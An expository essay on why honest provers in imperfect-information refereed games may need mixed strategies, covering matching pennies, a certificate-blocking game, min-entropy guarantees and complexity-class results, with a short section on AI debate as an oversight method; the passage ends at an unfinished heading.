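# Why competing provers need mixed strategies in imperfect-information refereed games

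## Refereed games, hidden information and mixed strategies

In a refereed game, two players with very great computing power, called provers, argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question before a much weaker referee. Theoretical computer scientists have studied these games since the late 1980s as a model of how someone with little time can learn the truth from two experts who disagree. The subject combines complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, with game theory, which supplies the idea of a mixed strategy. A player using a mixed strategy chooses among its possible plans at random, with probabilities fixed beforehand. Whether the prover with the true answer needs a mixed strategy depends largely on what it can see of the game.

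### The lawyers and the judge

*The Noisy Oracle Problem* (Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, 1990) motivated the model with a courtroom. Two lawyers who have studied a case at length present conflicting views of it to a judge who has little time. One lawyer wants the judge to get the facts right, because that lawyer's client then wins. The other wants to fool the judge, who does not know which lawyer is which.

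A judge who knows the rules of a board game but plays it badly can still settle a dispute between two lawyers about who wins from a given position if both sides play perfectly. The judge asks the lawyer who says White wins for a winning move, makes that move on the board, shows the new position to the lawyer who says Black wins, and continues in this way until the game ends. The truthful lawyer has backed the winning side, so they always have a winning move to offer. The judge only has to relay the moves and check that they are legal. The truthful lawyer doesn't need secrecy, and would win even if they gave their opponent a complete plan of play in advance.

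The formal definition replaces the case with an input x, a string of symbols that encodes the question. A yes-prover claims that the answer is yes and a no-prover claims that it is no. The referee is an algorithm, usually with access to random bits, that runs in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. It exchanges messages with the provers and then accepts (rules for yes) or rejects (rules for no). The word "referee" fits, *Short Quantum Games* explains, because this algorithm makes the provers keep to the rules and announces a winner at the end. The survey *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2008) gives the two conditions that make such a game a correct test:

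- If the true answer is yes, some yes-prover can make the referee accept with probability at least 2/3, whatever the no-prover does.
- If the true answer is no, some no-prover can make the referee reject with probability at least 2/3, whatever the yes-prover does.

The referee therefore accepts with probability at least 2/3 on one kind of input and at most 1/3 on the other, provided the prover whose claim about x is true plays well. This prover is called honest only because of that claim, and the definition allows it to send false messages if they help it win.

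Without the gap between 2/3 and 1/3, a referee may learn almost nothing from one play of the game. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, also describes an "exact" version of the model with a single threshold at 1/2, where the winning probabilities for a yes-input and a no-input may be almost equal.

Complexity theorists classify a type of game by the questions it can be used to decide, often using four classes. NP contains the questions whose yes-answers have a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. EXP contains those that an algorithm can answer in exponential time. NEXP, the exponential counterpart of NP, contains those whose yes-answers have a certificate, possibly exponentially long, that an algorithm can check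 in exponential time. Each class contains the ones before it. The largest of these classes that a type of refereed game can be used to decide depends on what the provers can see and remember.

### What a prover may not know

In the board-game protocol, both lawyers have perfect information because they know the position whenever they move. A player has imperfect information if it must sometimes move without knowing everything that has happened so far. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (Gutoski, 2010) distinguishes games in which every prover sees every message from games in which each prover sees only its own exchange with the referee. A prover can lack information for several reasons, and these do not all have the same consequences.

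A prover may have to speak at the same moment as its opponent. *Complexity limitations on one-turn quantum refereed games* (2020) treats the extreme case, where each prover sends a single message and the referee then decides. Feige and colleagues noticed that the order of speaking can matter a great deal. If the referee knows that the lying prover always speaks first and that the truthful prover hears what it says, the referee can settle any question. Each prover sends one bit, and the referee answers "yes" if the bits differ and "no" if they agree. The truthful prover, going second, picks the bit that makes the answer right. If the order is reversed, the lying prover can use the same trick, so the same rule gives the wrong answer every time.

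The referee may also question the provers in private. In Feigenbaum's general framework, every move passes through the referee, neither prover sees the referee's exchanges with the other, and the referee chooses how much to pass on. Perfect information is the special case in which the referee passes on everything. The referee may also toss private coins, random bits that it keeps to itself. In the game tree, these tosses are chance moves.

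A player with perfect recall remembers everything it has seen and done, while a player without it may have to act in a late round with no record of the early ones. This restriction makes sense even for an all-powerful prover because, as Gutoski points out, a forgetful player is equivalent to a team whose members want the same outcome but cannot talk to each other during the game.

Hidden information does not always force the honest prover to randomize. In Feige and colleagues' protocol for NP, neither prover sees what the other sends. The referee asks each for a certificate that the answer is yes and checks what comes back. If a certificate exists, the honest prover sends it and the referee answers yes. If none exists, the dishonest prover has nothing valid to send and the referee answers no. The honest prover always wins by following a fixed, predictable rule, because what it should send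 doesn't depend on what the other prover sent. Randomizing can become necessary only when there is such a dependence.

### Pure, mixed and behavior strategies

A pure strategy is a rule that gives one move for each situation the player can tell apart. Koller and Pfeffer, in *Generating and Solving Imperfect Information Games*, liken it to a how-to-play manual. Situations that a player cannot tell apart form an information set, and the manual can have only one entry for each set. A poker player's manual can have an entry for holding a pair of aces after the opponent raises, but that entry cannot give different instructions depending on whether she is bluffing.

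A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over manuals. In Feigenbaum's account, each prover looks at the input, draws one manual from its own distribution, independently of the other prover, and follows it to the end. In a behavior strategy, the player instead draws each move when it is due, independently of earlier draws.

For a player with perfect recall, it makes no difference whether the strategy is mixed or behavioral. Von Stengel (1999), in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, states Harold Kuhn's 1953 theorem that every mixed strategy of such a player has a matching behavior strategy that reaches each point of the game with the same probability, whatever the opponent does. Without perfect recall, a matching behavior strategy may not exist. Suppose a player must call heads or tails in two successive rounds and make the same call both times, but has forgotten the first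 call by the second round. Choosing at random between the plans "always heads" and "always tails" gives consistent calls that nobody can predict. Tossing a fair coin in each round gives consistent calls only half the time.

Mixed strategies can also be very large. A refereed game lasts polynomially many moves, but its tree of possible plays has exponential size, so a single manual does too. Feigenbaum notes that an arbitrary distribution over manuals could take doubly exponential space to write down.

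Let w(σ, τ) be the probability that the honest prover wins when it plays σ and its opponent plays τ, taken over the referee's coins and the players' own. The guarantee of σ is the minimum of w(σ, τ) over all τ, and a τ that attains this minimum is a best response to σ. It is enough to consider pure τ, because the result against a mixed τ is an average of the results against the pure strategies in it, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest term. The value of the game is the highest guarantee of any mixed strategy. The exploitability of σ is the value minus the guarantee of σ, which is how much guaranteed winning probability the prover loses by playing σ instead of an optimal strategy.

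### Matching pennies and the minimax theorem

The standard small example is matching pennies. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails. Even wins if the pennies match, and Odd wins if they differ. This is the judge's one-bit rule from above, except that the two lawyers write their bits at the same time in sealed envelopes.

Suppose that Even shows heads with some probability and that Odd knows this probability.

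| Even's chance of showing heads | Odd's best response | Even's guarantee | Even's exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tails | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | tails | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | either | 1/2 | 0 |

A fixed choice guarantees Even nothing, because Odd has a reply that beats it. If Even flips a fair coin instead, Even wins with probability 1/2 whatever Odd does. Odd can secure 1/2 in the same way, so Even cannot guarantee more, and the value of the game is 1/2.

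John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two players' best guarantees always meet like this. His minimax theorem covers every finite two-player zero-sum game, meaning a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Let A be the table of the first player's winning probabilities, with a row for each of its pure strategies and a column for each of its opponent's, and let x and y be mixed strategies, written as lists of probabilities. Then

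max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy).

The left side is the payoff the first player can guarantee if it must announce its distribution x before the opponent chooses. The right side is the payoff the opponent can hold it to if the opponent must announce y first. With only pure strategies, these numbers can be far apart. In matching pennies they are 0 and 1, because whoever announces a fixed choice loses. With mixed strategies they are equal. This was not obvious at the time, and *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* reports that Émile Borel had suspected that some games have no value even when players may randomize.

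Von Stengel derives the theorem from linear programming, the theory of maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. The first player looks for probabilities x and the largest number v such that x wins with probability at least v against every column. The opponent looks for probabilities y and the smallest number u such that no row wins against y with probability above u. These two linear programs are duals of each other, so their optimal values are equal by the duality theorem.

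A mixed strategy's guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the distribution perfectly and chooses its own strategy to suit, as long as it doesn't know the outcome of the random draw. Odd gains nothing from knowing that Even plans to toss a fair coin, but if Odd can see how the coin landed, Even's guarantee falls back to 0. Koller and Pfeffer think this is especially important for computer players, because an opponent may have access to a program's code or may work out how it plays by testing it intensively. An optimal randomized strategy loses nothing when that happens, whereas a deterministic strategy in a game like scissors-paper-stone can be beaten every time once the opponent knows it.

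In chess, both players see the whole board, so an optimal deterministic strategy exists, and a player could publish it without being worse off. Optimal poker strategies, by contrast, use randomness, as Kuhn showed in 1950 for a simplified game with a three-card deck.

A value of 1/2 is no use to a referee, because a judge who relied on the sealed envelopes would do no better against good play than by flipping a coin. A small change to the game raises the value. Suppose one player hides a token in one of three boxes and the other opens a single box, with the hider winning if it is empty. A hider who always uses the same box has a guarantee of 0, while one who picks a box uniformly at random has a guarantee of 2/3, which is exactly the threshold in the definition of a refereed game. Randomness can therefore determine whether a prover meets the threshold or is sure to lose, and Feigenbaum accordingly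 calls mixed strategies essential to the framework for imperfect-information games.

### Debate between AI systems

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using a game of this kind to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two models receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human, or a weaker model standing in for one, then decides who won. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, typically through self-play, in which a model plays against itself or its earlier versions. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", so a model trained to win would learn to tell the truth. As Irving and colleagues say, whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

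In its basic form, this debate resembles the board game more than the sealed envelopes, because each model sees everything the other has said. Irving and colleagues note that a designer might instead have the models speak simultaneously, to remove any advantage from going first or last. Training then aims for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, rather than a single best line of play. They also note that the models' limited capacity can have a similar effect. A debater that cannot work out everything its opponent might be computing may face something like a game with hidden information, even though every statement is in plain view. One remedy they suggest is to give each model access to the other's internal activations from earlier turns.

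Debate designers may also have reasons to hide information, for instance by questioning the two models separately so that neither can fit its story to the other's. Does the debater with the true answer then have to be unpredictable?

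## Proofs about single games: when a fixed strategy fails and when it is enough

In some games a prover needs a mixed strategy, and a game with one move on each side is enough to prove it. In the certificate game, the yes-prover sends the referee a string that is supposed to certify that the answer is yes. The no-prover, without seeing this string, names one string to block. The referee accepts exactly when the yes-prover's string is a valid certificate and the no-prover has not blocked it.

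### Eight certificates and one block

On a yes-instance, an input whose true answer is yes, the yes-prover is the honest prover. Suppose the input has exactly 8 valid certificates. If the yes-prover always sends the third, it loses every time to an opponent who blocks the third, though it beats every other opponent. The same is true for each of the other seven certificates, and an invalid string loses to every opponent. Every pure strategy therefore has a guarantee of 0.

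If the yes-prover picks one of the 8 valid certificates uniformly at random, any string the no-prover names matches it with probability at most 1/8, so the yes-prover is guaranteed to win with probability at least 7/8. This is the value of the game, because no other mixture guarantees more. If the no-prover also picks one of the 8 uniformly at random, each valid certificate gets through with probability exactly 7/8.

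The no-prover has no winning pure strategy here either. If it always blocks the third certificate, for example, a yes-prover that knows this will send the fifth. If the no-prover blocks at random, the yes-prover does best by sending the certificate that the no-prover blocks least often. At least one of the 8 certificates is blocked with probability 1/8 or less, so the no-prover can guarantee itself at most a 1/8 chance of winning, which it achieves only by blocking all 8 with equal probability.

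A no-instance has no valid certificate, so the referee rejects whatever the provers do. The no-prover, who is the honest prover in this case, wins with any string.

With mixed strategies, the yes-prover can make the referee accept a yes-instance with probability 7/8, and the referee never accepts a no-instance. This more than satisfies the definition of a refereed game. With pure strategies, the acceptance probability that the yes-prover could guarantee would be 0 on both kinds of input, so it would not distinguish them. Feigenbaum mentions that earlier attempts to match complexity classes with imperfect-information games had restricted the players to pure strategies, with unsatisfactory results.

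For any question in NP, adding a three-bit tag turns one valid certificate into 8 valid strings. The yes-prover attaches the tag to its certificate, and the referee ignores the tag when checking validity but counts strings with different tags as different. The yes-prover can send the same certificate every time and randomize only the tag, so the unpredictability it needs may have nothing to do with the content of its argument.

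### The guarantee as a function of min-entropy

Suppose the yes-prover sends certificate c with probability p(c) and never sends an invalid string. A no-prover who blocks c wins exactly when the yes-prover has sent c, so the yes-prover wins with probability 1 − p(c). The best response is to block the likeliest certificate. Hence

guarantee of p = 1 − max p(c).

The min-entropy of p, written H(p) here, is minus the base-2 logarithm of that largest probability. The largest probability is therefore 2 to the power −H(p), and

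guarantee of p = 1 − 2^(−H(p)).

The exploitability of p is its largest probability minus 1/8.

| How the yes-prover chooses | Largest probability | Min-entropy in bits | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| always the same certificate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| one certificate half the time, otherwise one of the other seven at random | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| uniformly among three | 1/3 | 1.58 | 2/3 |
| uniformly among four | 1/4 | 2 | 3/4 |
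| uniformly among all eight | 1/8 | 3 | 7/8 |

Each extra bit of min-entropy halves the probability of losing. To win with probability 2/3, the referee's threshold, the yes-prover needs log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.58, which it gets by choosing uniformly at random among three certificates.

Shannon entropy, the more familiar measure of randomness, would give the wrong ranking because it averages over all the outcomes. The distribution in the second row has 2.40 bits of entropy, more than the 2 bits of an even choice among four certificates, but its guarantee is only 1/2, against 3/4 for the even choice. The no-prover can block only one certificate and blocks the likeliest, so the variety among the other seven doesn't help. Anything that concentrates a player's choices on the likeliest certificate, such as a low sampling temperature in a language model, lowers the guarantee in this game.

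### If one prover moves in public

The 7/8 depends on neither prover seeing the other's move before making its own. If the no-prover sees the certificate before choosing its block, it blocks that certificate and wins, just as Odd wins at matching pennies after seeing Even's coin.

If the no-prover must instead announce its block first, the yes-prover has a pure strategy that always wins. It sends the first valid certificate on the list that the no-prover has not blocked.

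| Who sees what on a yes-instance | Best guarantee with a pure strategy | Best guarantee with a mixed strategy |
|---|---|---|
| the no-prover sees the certificate first | 0 | 0 |
| neither prover sees the other's move | 0 | 7/8 |
| the yes-prover sees the block first | 1 | 1 |

The honest prover gains from randomizing only in the middle row. When the certificate is public, the protocol fails even if the prover randomizes perfectly. A referee who learned that the no-prover could eavesdrop would have to change the protocol, because no strategy for the honest prover would make it work.

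### Winning with certainty

Even when a game has a great deal of hidden information, the honest prover always has a good fixed strategy under perfect completeness, the requirement that it be able to win with probability exactly 1 whatever its opponent does.

Suppose a mixed strategy σ achieves this in a finite game. Let p(s) be the probability that σ draws the pure strategy s. Against any opposing strategy τ, the probability that σ wins is an average:

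w(σ, τ) = sum over s of p(s) · w(s, τ) = 1.

No term w(s, τ) can exceed 1, so if any term with positive weight were below 1, the average would be too. Every pure strategy that σ plays with positive probability therefore beats τ with certainty. Since τ was arbitrary, each of these pure strategies beats every opposing strategy with certainty, so the honest prover can pick one and use it every time.

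The conclusion no longer holds when the winning probability is even slightly below 1. If the certificate game has N valid certificates instead of 8, the uniform mixture guarantees a winning probability of 1 − 1/N, while every pure strategy still guarantees 0. With 100-bit certificates, all of them valid, an honest prover that randomizes loses less than once in 10³⁰ games, which an observer could never distinguish from certain victory by watching it play. If the prover uses a fixed strategy instead, it loses every game to an opponent who knows that strategy.

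The same averaging shows why. Suppose σ loses with probability at most ε against every opponent. The games in which σ draws s and then loses are only some of its losses, so p(s) · (1 − w(s, τ)) is at most ε, and

w(s, τ) ≥ 1 − ε/p(s).

If σ draws s half the time and ε is one in a million, then s loses at most two games in a million. The bound is useless when p(s) is no larger than ε. In the certificate game both are 1/N, so the bound is exactly 0, which is the true guarantee of a fixed certificate. A mixed strategy can therefore have a very small error when no pure strategy is good only if it is spread over a very large number of plans.

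The argument also needs the game to be finite. *Randomness for Free* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2010) gives an example of an endless game in which a player repeatedly chooses between two actions without knowing which of two states the game is in. The right action depends on the state, and the opponent sees everything. If the player tosses a fair coin each time, every attempt reaches the goal with probability 1/2, so the player eventually succeeds with probability 1. No pure strategy wins, because the opponent can make every guess in a fixed sequence wrong. Averaging fails here because the coin tosses define a distribution over infinitely many endless sequences of guesses, each with probability 0. For any given opponent, almost all sequences win, but it doesn't follow that a single sequence beats every opponent. A refereed game ends after polynomially many moves with messages of bounded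 length, so this problem doesn't arise.

### When both provers see every message

Pure strategies also suffice in finite games of perfect information, even if neither player can win for certain. Aumann (1960), in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, attributes this theorem on two-person zero-sum games to von Neumann, while Birch (1955), in *On games with almost complete information*, credits Ernst Zermelo with the first proof. The method is backward induction. At the last move of the game, the player whose turn it is can compare the outcomes and choose the best, and choosing at random between moves cannot give a better result. Given that choice, the player who moves just before can do the same, and so on back to the start.

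Aumann says that players traditionally mix to hide their intentions, which should be unnecessary when nothing in the game is hidden. He also shows that players may mix for a different reason if the game isn't zero-sum. In his example, player 1 can either take payoffs of 2 for himself and 1 for player 2, or let player 2 choose between (6, 0) and (0, 6). If player 2 chooses each half the time, both average 3. Player 2 doesn't need secrecy for this and could just as well announce that he will alternate. Competing provers in a refereed game can't both gain this way, because one wins exactly when the other loses.

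Even if both provers in a refereed game see every message, they may have less information than chess players, because the referee may have tossed private coins. Neither prover then knows the exact position, so it is not obvious where backward induction could start. Feige and colleagues address this case in their Theorem 2, which says that a polynomial-time referee with private coins can decide nothing outside PSPACE if all messages are public and, in each round, the dishonest prover hears the honest one before speaking. They wanted to limit what the referee can learn, but their proof works by calculating the value of a game, and it also yields pure strategies.

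Suppose the referee runs for at most t steps. It then uses at most t coin tosses, and there are 2ᵗ equally likely strings of results. The proof draws a tree in which every path is a possible public record of the game, with one branch for each message that the yes-prover, the no-prover or the referee might send. A coin string agrees with a path if a referee with those coins, on receiving the provers' messages along the path, would have sent exactly the referee's messages along it. Each point of the tree gets a number:

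- At the end of a path, count the coin strings that agree with the path and make the referee accept.
- Where the yes-prover speaks, take the largest number among the branches.
- Where the no-prover speaks, take the smallest.
- Where the referee speaks, add the numbers up.

The true answer is yes exactly when the number at the root is more than half of 2ᵗ.

At the referee's turns, the calculation adds the branches' values because each coin string consistent with the record so far makes the referee send exactly one message, and so belongs to exactly one branch. A message the referee would never send is consistent with no string and contributes 0, so the calculation doesn't need a list in advance of the messages the referee could send.

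A variant of the certificate game illustrates the rules. The referee does the blocking, using three private coin tosses to pick one of the 8 certificates. If the yes-prover sends any valid certificate, 7 of the 8 coin strings lead to acceptance, so the number at the root is 7. Now suppose the referee first announces whether the blocked certificate is among the first four or the last four. Four coin strings agree with each announcement. After "first four", sending the second certificate succeeds for 3 of those strings, while sending the fifth succeeds for all 4, so the yes-prover's best number is 4. It is also 4 after "last four", so the sum at the root is 8 and the yes-prover always wins.

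Finally, suppose the no-prover decides publicly, before anything else happens, whether the referee gives this hint. The number is 8 with the hint and 7 without it, so the no-prover declines. The root therefore has the number 7, which is more than half of 8, and the value of the game is 7/8. The yes-prover achieves this value without randomizing, by always sending the first certificate when there is no hint.

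### Why hidden coins do not call for mixing

The calculation assumes that everyone can work out how likely each coin string is from the public record alone. Let h be the record so far. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coins came up r, given h, is proportional to

P(r) · A(r, h) · Y(h) · N(h).

Here P(r) is the probability of coin string r before play, which is the same for every string. A(r, h) is 1 if r agrees with h and 0 if it doesn't. Y(h) is the product of the probabilities with which the yes-prover's strategy sends its messages in h, and N(h) is the same product for the no-prover. Both provers see only the public record, so Y(h) and N(h) don't depend on r and cancel when we divide by the total over all strings. Every coin string that agrees with the record is therefore equally likely, whatever strategies the provers used.

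In *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues (2012) call this property strategy independence of beliefs. They identify its absence as the main obstacle to backward induction in games where players know different things. If what a past message reveals depends on the sender's strategy, nobody can solve the end of the game before settling how the players behave at the beginning. When messages are public and only the referee has seen the coins, a prover can solve the end of the game first.

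So at each turn, a prover chooses from a list of messages, each with a definite number attached. Drawing a message at random gives an average of these numbers, which cannot beat the best one. Always choosing the message with the best number, and breaking ties alphabetically, is therefore a pure strategy that secures the value of the game. The hidden coins behave like dice that the referee throws in full view when it needs them, as in backgammon, where players don't know the next roll but have no need to bluff.

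In Feige and colleagues' theorem the honest prover always speaks first, while the tree always puts the yes-prover first. The tree therefore matches the real order on a yes-instance, but on a no-instance it lets the honest no-prover hear its opponent before replying, which can't happen in the real game. This advantage can only lower the number at the root, and the proof needs that number to be below half on a no-instance, so the proof still holds. In a game with a fixed, known order of speaking, the tree gives the exact value.

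The restriction to PSPACE holds because an algorithm can explore the tree one path at a time, storing only a message and a running count for each point on the current path. Feige and colleagues show that this takes memory on the order of t², although the tree is exponentially large. They note that the proof no longer holds when neither prover can see the other's messages.

### What unequal knowledge changes

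In the certificate game, each prover knows its own string but not the other's. After the yes-prover sends a certificate, the no-prover's belief about which one it sent is p, the yes-prover's strategy. If the yes-prover always sends the third certificate, the no-prover is certain of this and can act on it.

When the referee's coins, rather than the no-prover, pick the block, the yes-prover still has to act without knowing which certificate is unsafe, and the best it can guarantee is still 7/8. But the risk is now 1/8 for every certificate however the yes-prover plays, so a fixed certificate is as good as a random one. A no-prover who picks the block, by contrast, can choose it based on how the yes-prover tends to play. Chatterjee and colleagues prove more generally that if only one player has choices to make, a pure strategy does as well as a randomized one, however little that player can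 see.

They also find that a fixed strategy is enough when two players take turns and both see everything. Randomizing can help in all the other classes they compare, including games where both players see the whole position but move simultaneously, and games where only one player has a restricted view. Simultaneous moves can be treated as a case of hidden information, because turn-taking can simulate them if the second player cannot see the move the first has just made.

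Hidden chance moves do matter when one player knows more about them than the other. In poker every bet is public and the players take turns, but each has seen cards that the other hasn't. What the opponent can infer from a bet depends on how the bettor plays. Suppose a player holds a strong or a weak hand with equal probability, always bets the strong one, and bets the weak one with probability b. After a bet, the chance that the hand is strong is 1/(1 + b), which is 1 if the player never bluffs and 1/2 if the player always does. The bettor's factor in the formula above depends on the cards, so it no longer cancels.

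A game that can be solved by backward induction may still require mixed strategies. *Zero-Sum Games with "Almost" Perfect Information* covers games, typically poker, in which the players move in sequence but remain uncertain about an initial chance move. A form of backward induction still gives the value, but the optimal strategies it produces may require randomization. The method of Nayyar and colleagues likewise replaces a long game with a series of one-stage games, and the players may have to randomize within a stage. Suppose two provers play the certificate game ten times and the referee publishes both strings after each round. Everyone knows the moves from earlier rounds, so one can analyze the rounds from last to first. But the moves within each round are still hidden, and on a yes-instance the honest prover still has to randomize.

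Birch reports a theorem of Norman Dalkey and of Richard Otter and John Dunne that a game has an equilibrium in pure strategies if every player has complete information about every other player. This condition applies to the "inflated" game, in which players are also given any information they could already work out from their own plans. The condition concerns what the players know about each other, so two provers who see every message satisfy it even if they know nothing about the referee's coins.

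In the opposite direction, Vasilescu (1978), in *On extensive games and almost complete information*, proves that if a fully inflated game structure is strictly determined for a player, so that this player can do without mixing, then the player must have almost complete information. The result is about structures, which are game trees without payoffs attached. In a particular game, a prover can be unable to see some of the other's moves and still have a good pure strategy, because the payoffs may make the hidden moves irrelevant.

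### The protocol and the question

If the no-prover cannot block, the certificate game becomes Feige and colleagues' protocol for NP, in which the honest prover has no reason to randomize. The input, the certificates and the true answer stay the same, and the provers still cannot see each other's messages.

A designer could keep the block and still remove the need to randomize. The referee could publish the block before asking for a certificate. It could also let the yes-prover send two certificates and accept if at least one is valid and unblocked. The no-prover can block only one of them, so a fixed pair always wins. The need to randomize therefore comes from the rule that lets one correct guess defeat a valid proof, and the same question may have another protocol without that rule.

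*Complexity limitations on one-turn quantum refereed games* reports that, when each prover sends just one message and the messages are ordinary strings rather than quantum states, these games decide the same questions whether the provers must send fixed strings or may draw them at random. Every question such games can decide therefore has a protocol with deterministic honest provers, though its referee may have to follow different rules from those used with randomizing provers.

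## Proofs about complexity classes: what changes when provers may randomize

Changing the rules of the certificate game removed the need to randomize without changing the question that the game decides. To find out whether randomizing affects which questions can be decided, one has to compare all protocols of a given type, which complexity classes make possible. If a type of game decides one class of questions with fixed strategies and a different class with mixed ones, then some questions can be decided with one kind of strategy but not the other, whichever protocol of that type is used.

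### Models that allow only fixed strategies

Early models of hidden information in complexity theory did not let the players toss coins. In *Multiple-person alternation*, Peterson and Reif (1979) extended the alternating Turing machine, which models computation as a two-player game, to teams of players with incomplete information. In *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information*, Reif (1984) studied games in which each player keeps part of the position private, and proved that deciding who wins the hardest of them takes doubly exponential time. These games limit memory rather than length, so a play may last exponentially many moves. The result therefore doesn't carry over directly to refereed games, which end after polynomially many moves.

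Logical formulas give a simpler example of a fixed-strategy model. In a quantified Boolean formula, two players take turns setting variables to true or false, and one of them wants to make the formula true. When both see every earlier choice, deciding who wins is as hard as any question in PSPACE. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, describe a later variant in which some choices may depend only on some of the earlier ones. Deciding whether such a formula is true is as hard as any question in NEXP. The formula is true only if some fixed set of rules for the restricted choices works in every case, and a table of these rules can be exponentially long.

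Matching pennies can be written as the formula "for every x there is a y, chosen without seeing x, that equals x". This formula is false because no fixed y equals both values of x. The formula in which y must differ from x is also false. Neither player has a fixed strategy that wins, so a yes-prover's lack of a winning strategy doesn't show that the no-prover has one. A refereed game needs the honest prover to have a good strategy on both yes and no inputs, which helps explain why Feigenbaum considers the pure-strategy models unsatisfactory.

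### Exact and approximate refereeing

In *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995) built a framework that allows mixed strategies and studied how the class of decidable questions depends on what the provers see and remember. The framework has two acceptance rules. The approximate rule uses the thresholds 2/3 and 1/3 from the definition of a refereed game, and the designer must ensure that no input leads to a game whose value lies between them. The exact rule uses a single threshold of 1/2. An input is a yes-instance if the value of its game to the yes-prover is at least 1/2, and a no-instance otherwise. Since every game has a value, any referee defines a question under the exact rule, even if its games are useless in practice.

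The table combines the results of Feigenbaum and colleagues with those Feige and Kilian published in 1997. A round is one question to each prover and one answer from each. The class coNEXP is defined like NEXP, but with certificates for no-answers instead of yes-answers.

| What the provers see and remember | Exact rule | Approximate rule |
|---|---|---|
| both have perfect information | PSPACE | PSPACE |
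| both have perfect recall, one round | within EXP | PSPACE |
| both have perfect recall, polynomially many rounds | EXP | EXP |
| only the yes-prover has imperfect recall | NEXP | NEXP |
| only the no-prover has imperfect recall | coNEXP | coNEXP |

The class in the first row hardly changes under any variation researchers have tried. Feigenbaum reports that it is still PSPACE if one player picks random moves, or if the referee reads only a constant number of bits of a suitably encoded game. She knows of no class that games of imperfect information characterize as robustly. For provers with perfect recall, whether the exact and approximate rules are equivalent seems to depend on the number of rounds. The exact rule is more demanding because an algorithm for it must distinguish a value of 1/2 from values just below it, while an algorithm for the approximate rule can have a sizeable error.

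As Gutoski describes it, the algorithm behind the one-round result guesses the probabilities in the provers' strategies and reads through them once, so it never stores an exponentially large strategy. He lists the intermediate case, where the number of messages is a constant greater than two, as open.

In the fourth row, hidden information greatly increases what the referee can decide, but the honest prover still doesn't need to randomize. A forgetful yes-prover can play the role of two provers who cannot communicate, which is enough to decide every problem in NEXP while the no-prover stays silent. The yes-prover therefore has no opponent to outguess, and on a no-instance the honest no-prover has nothing to do.

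If both provers are forgetful, the exact class is unknown, but Gutoski gives lower and upper bounds. The lower bound is the class of questions that an exponential-time algorithm can answer with an oracle for NP. The upper bound lies in the second level of the exponential hierarchy. It contains the questions that can be written both as "is there an exponentially long string such that every exponentially long reply to it passes a given check?" and as "does every exponentially long string have an exponentially long reply that passes a given check?"

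### A prover who has read the other's plan

*Alternation in Interaction* (Kiwi, Lund and colleagues, 1995) gives the sharpest comparison of fixed and random strategies. Its example is an undecided voter who talks privately with a Democrat and a Republican, after the Republican has stolen the Democrat's briefing book. In the formal game, the first prover argues that the answer is yes and fixes its strategy before play. The second prover reads that strategy before fixing its own. The referee asks each prover one question, and neither prover sees the other's question or answer.

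On a yes-instance, the first prover must have a fixed strategy that convinces the referee with high probability even if the second prover knows that strategy. On a no-instance, the second prover must be able to defeat every fixed strategy the first might choose. The prover who knows its opponent's strategy is therefore the honest one on a no-instance and the dishonest one on a yes-instance.

In the small version of the game, the referee tosses on the order of log n coins for an input of length n, and each answer has a constant number of bits. There are therefore only polynomially many coin strings and possible questions, so the first prover's entire strategy fits into a polynomial-size table. This puts the small version in NP, because the table serves as a certificate. Given the table, an algorithm can find the second prover's best answer to each question separately and add up the resulting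 probability of acceptance.

To show that the small version reaches all of NP, Kiwi and colleagues start from a proof system with two cooperating provers, A and B, who cannot talk to each other. On a yes-instance, A and B can always convince the referee. On a no-instance, they succeed with probability at most ε. In the competing game, the first prover claims that a convincing pair exists and speaks for both of them:

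1. The referee draws the questions that it would have put to A and B.
2. It picks one of the two at random and asks the first prover for that answer.
3. It sends both questions to the second prover and asks how the first prover would answer each.
4. If the second prover misreports the answer that the first actually gave, the referee accepts. Otherwise, it accepts if the two reported answers would have convinced it in the cooperative proof.

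On a yes-instance, the true answers are convincing, so the second prover has to lie about at least one of them to get a rejection. It doesn't know which question the referee asked, so the referee catches the lie at least half the time. On a no-instance, the second prover looks up both answers in the first prover's table and reports them truthfully. The referee then accepts with probability at most ε, because that table amounts to a pair of fixed strategies for A and B.

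A winning chance of 1/2 is too low for the honest first prover, so the referee runs m copies of the protocol at once. It draws m pairs of questions, picks one question from each pair, and requires the second prover to report the first prover's answers for every one of the 2ᵐ possible picks. The reports for any two different picks cover both halves of at least one pair, so if both reports are truthful, the referee has a convincing pair of answers and accepts. The second prover can therefore win only by being truthful about a single pick that matches the referee's, which happens with probability at most 2⁻ᵐ. The error on a no-instance grows to at most m · 2ᵐ⁻¹ · ε. With m = 3, the two errors are at most 1/8 and 12ε, so setting ε to 1/96 makes both at most 1/8. An earlier theorem of Feige and Kilian supplies cooperative proofs for every question in NP with ε an arbitrarily small constant.

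In the large version, the referee may toss polynomially many coins and the answers may have polynomial length. The first prover's table can then be exponentially long, and these games decide exactly the languages in NEXP. Kiwi and colleagues also consider longer sequences, in which provers on alternating sides fix their strategies one after another. In the small version, each additional prover raises the class by one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that starts with NP and lies inside PSPACE.

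### What happens when both provers randomize

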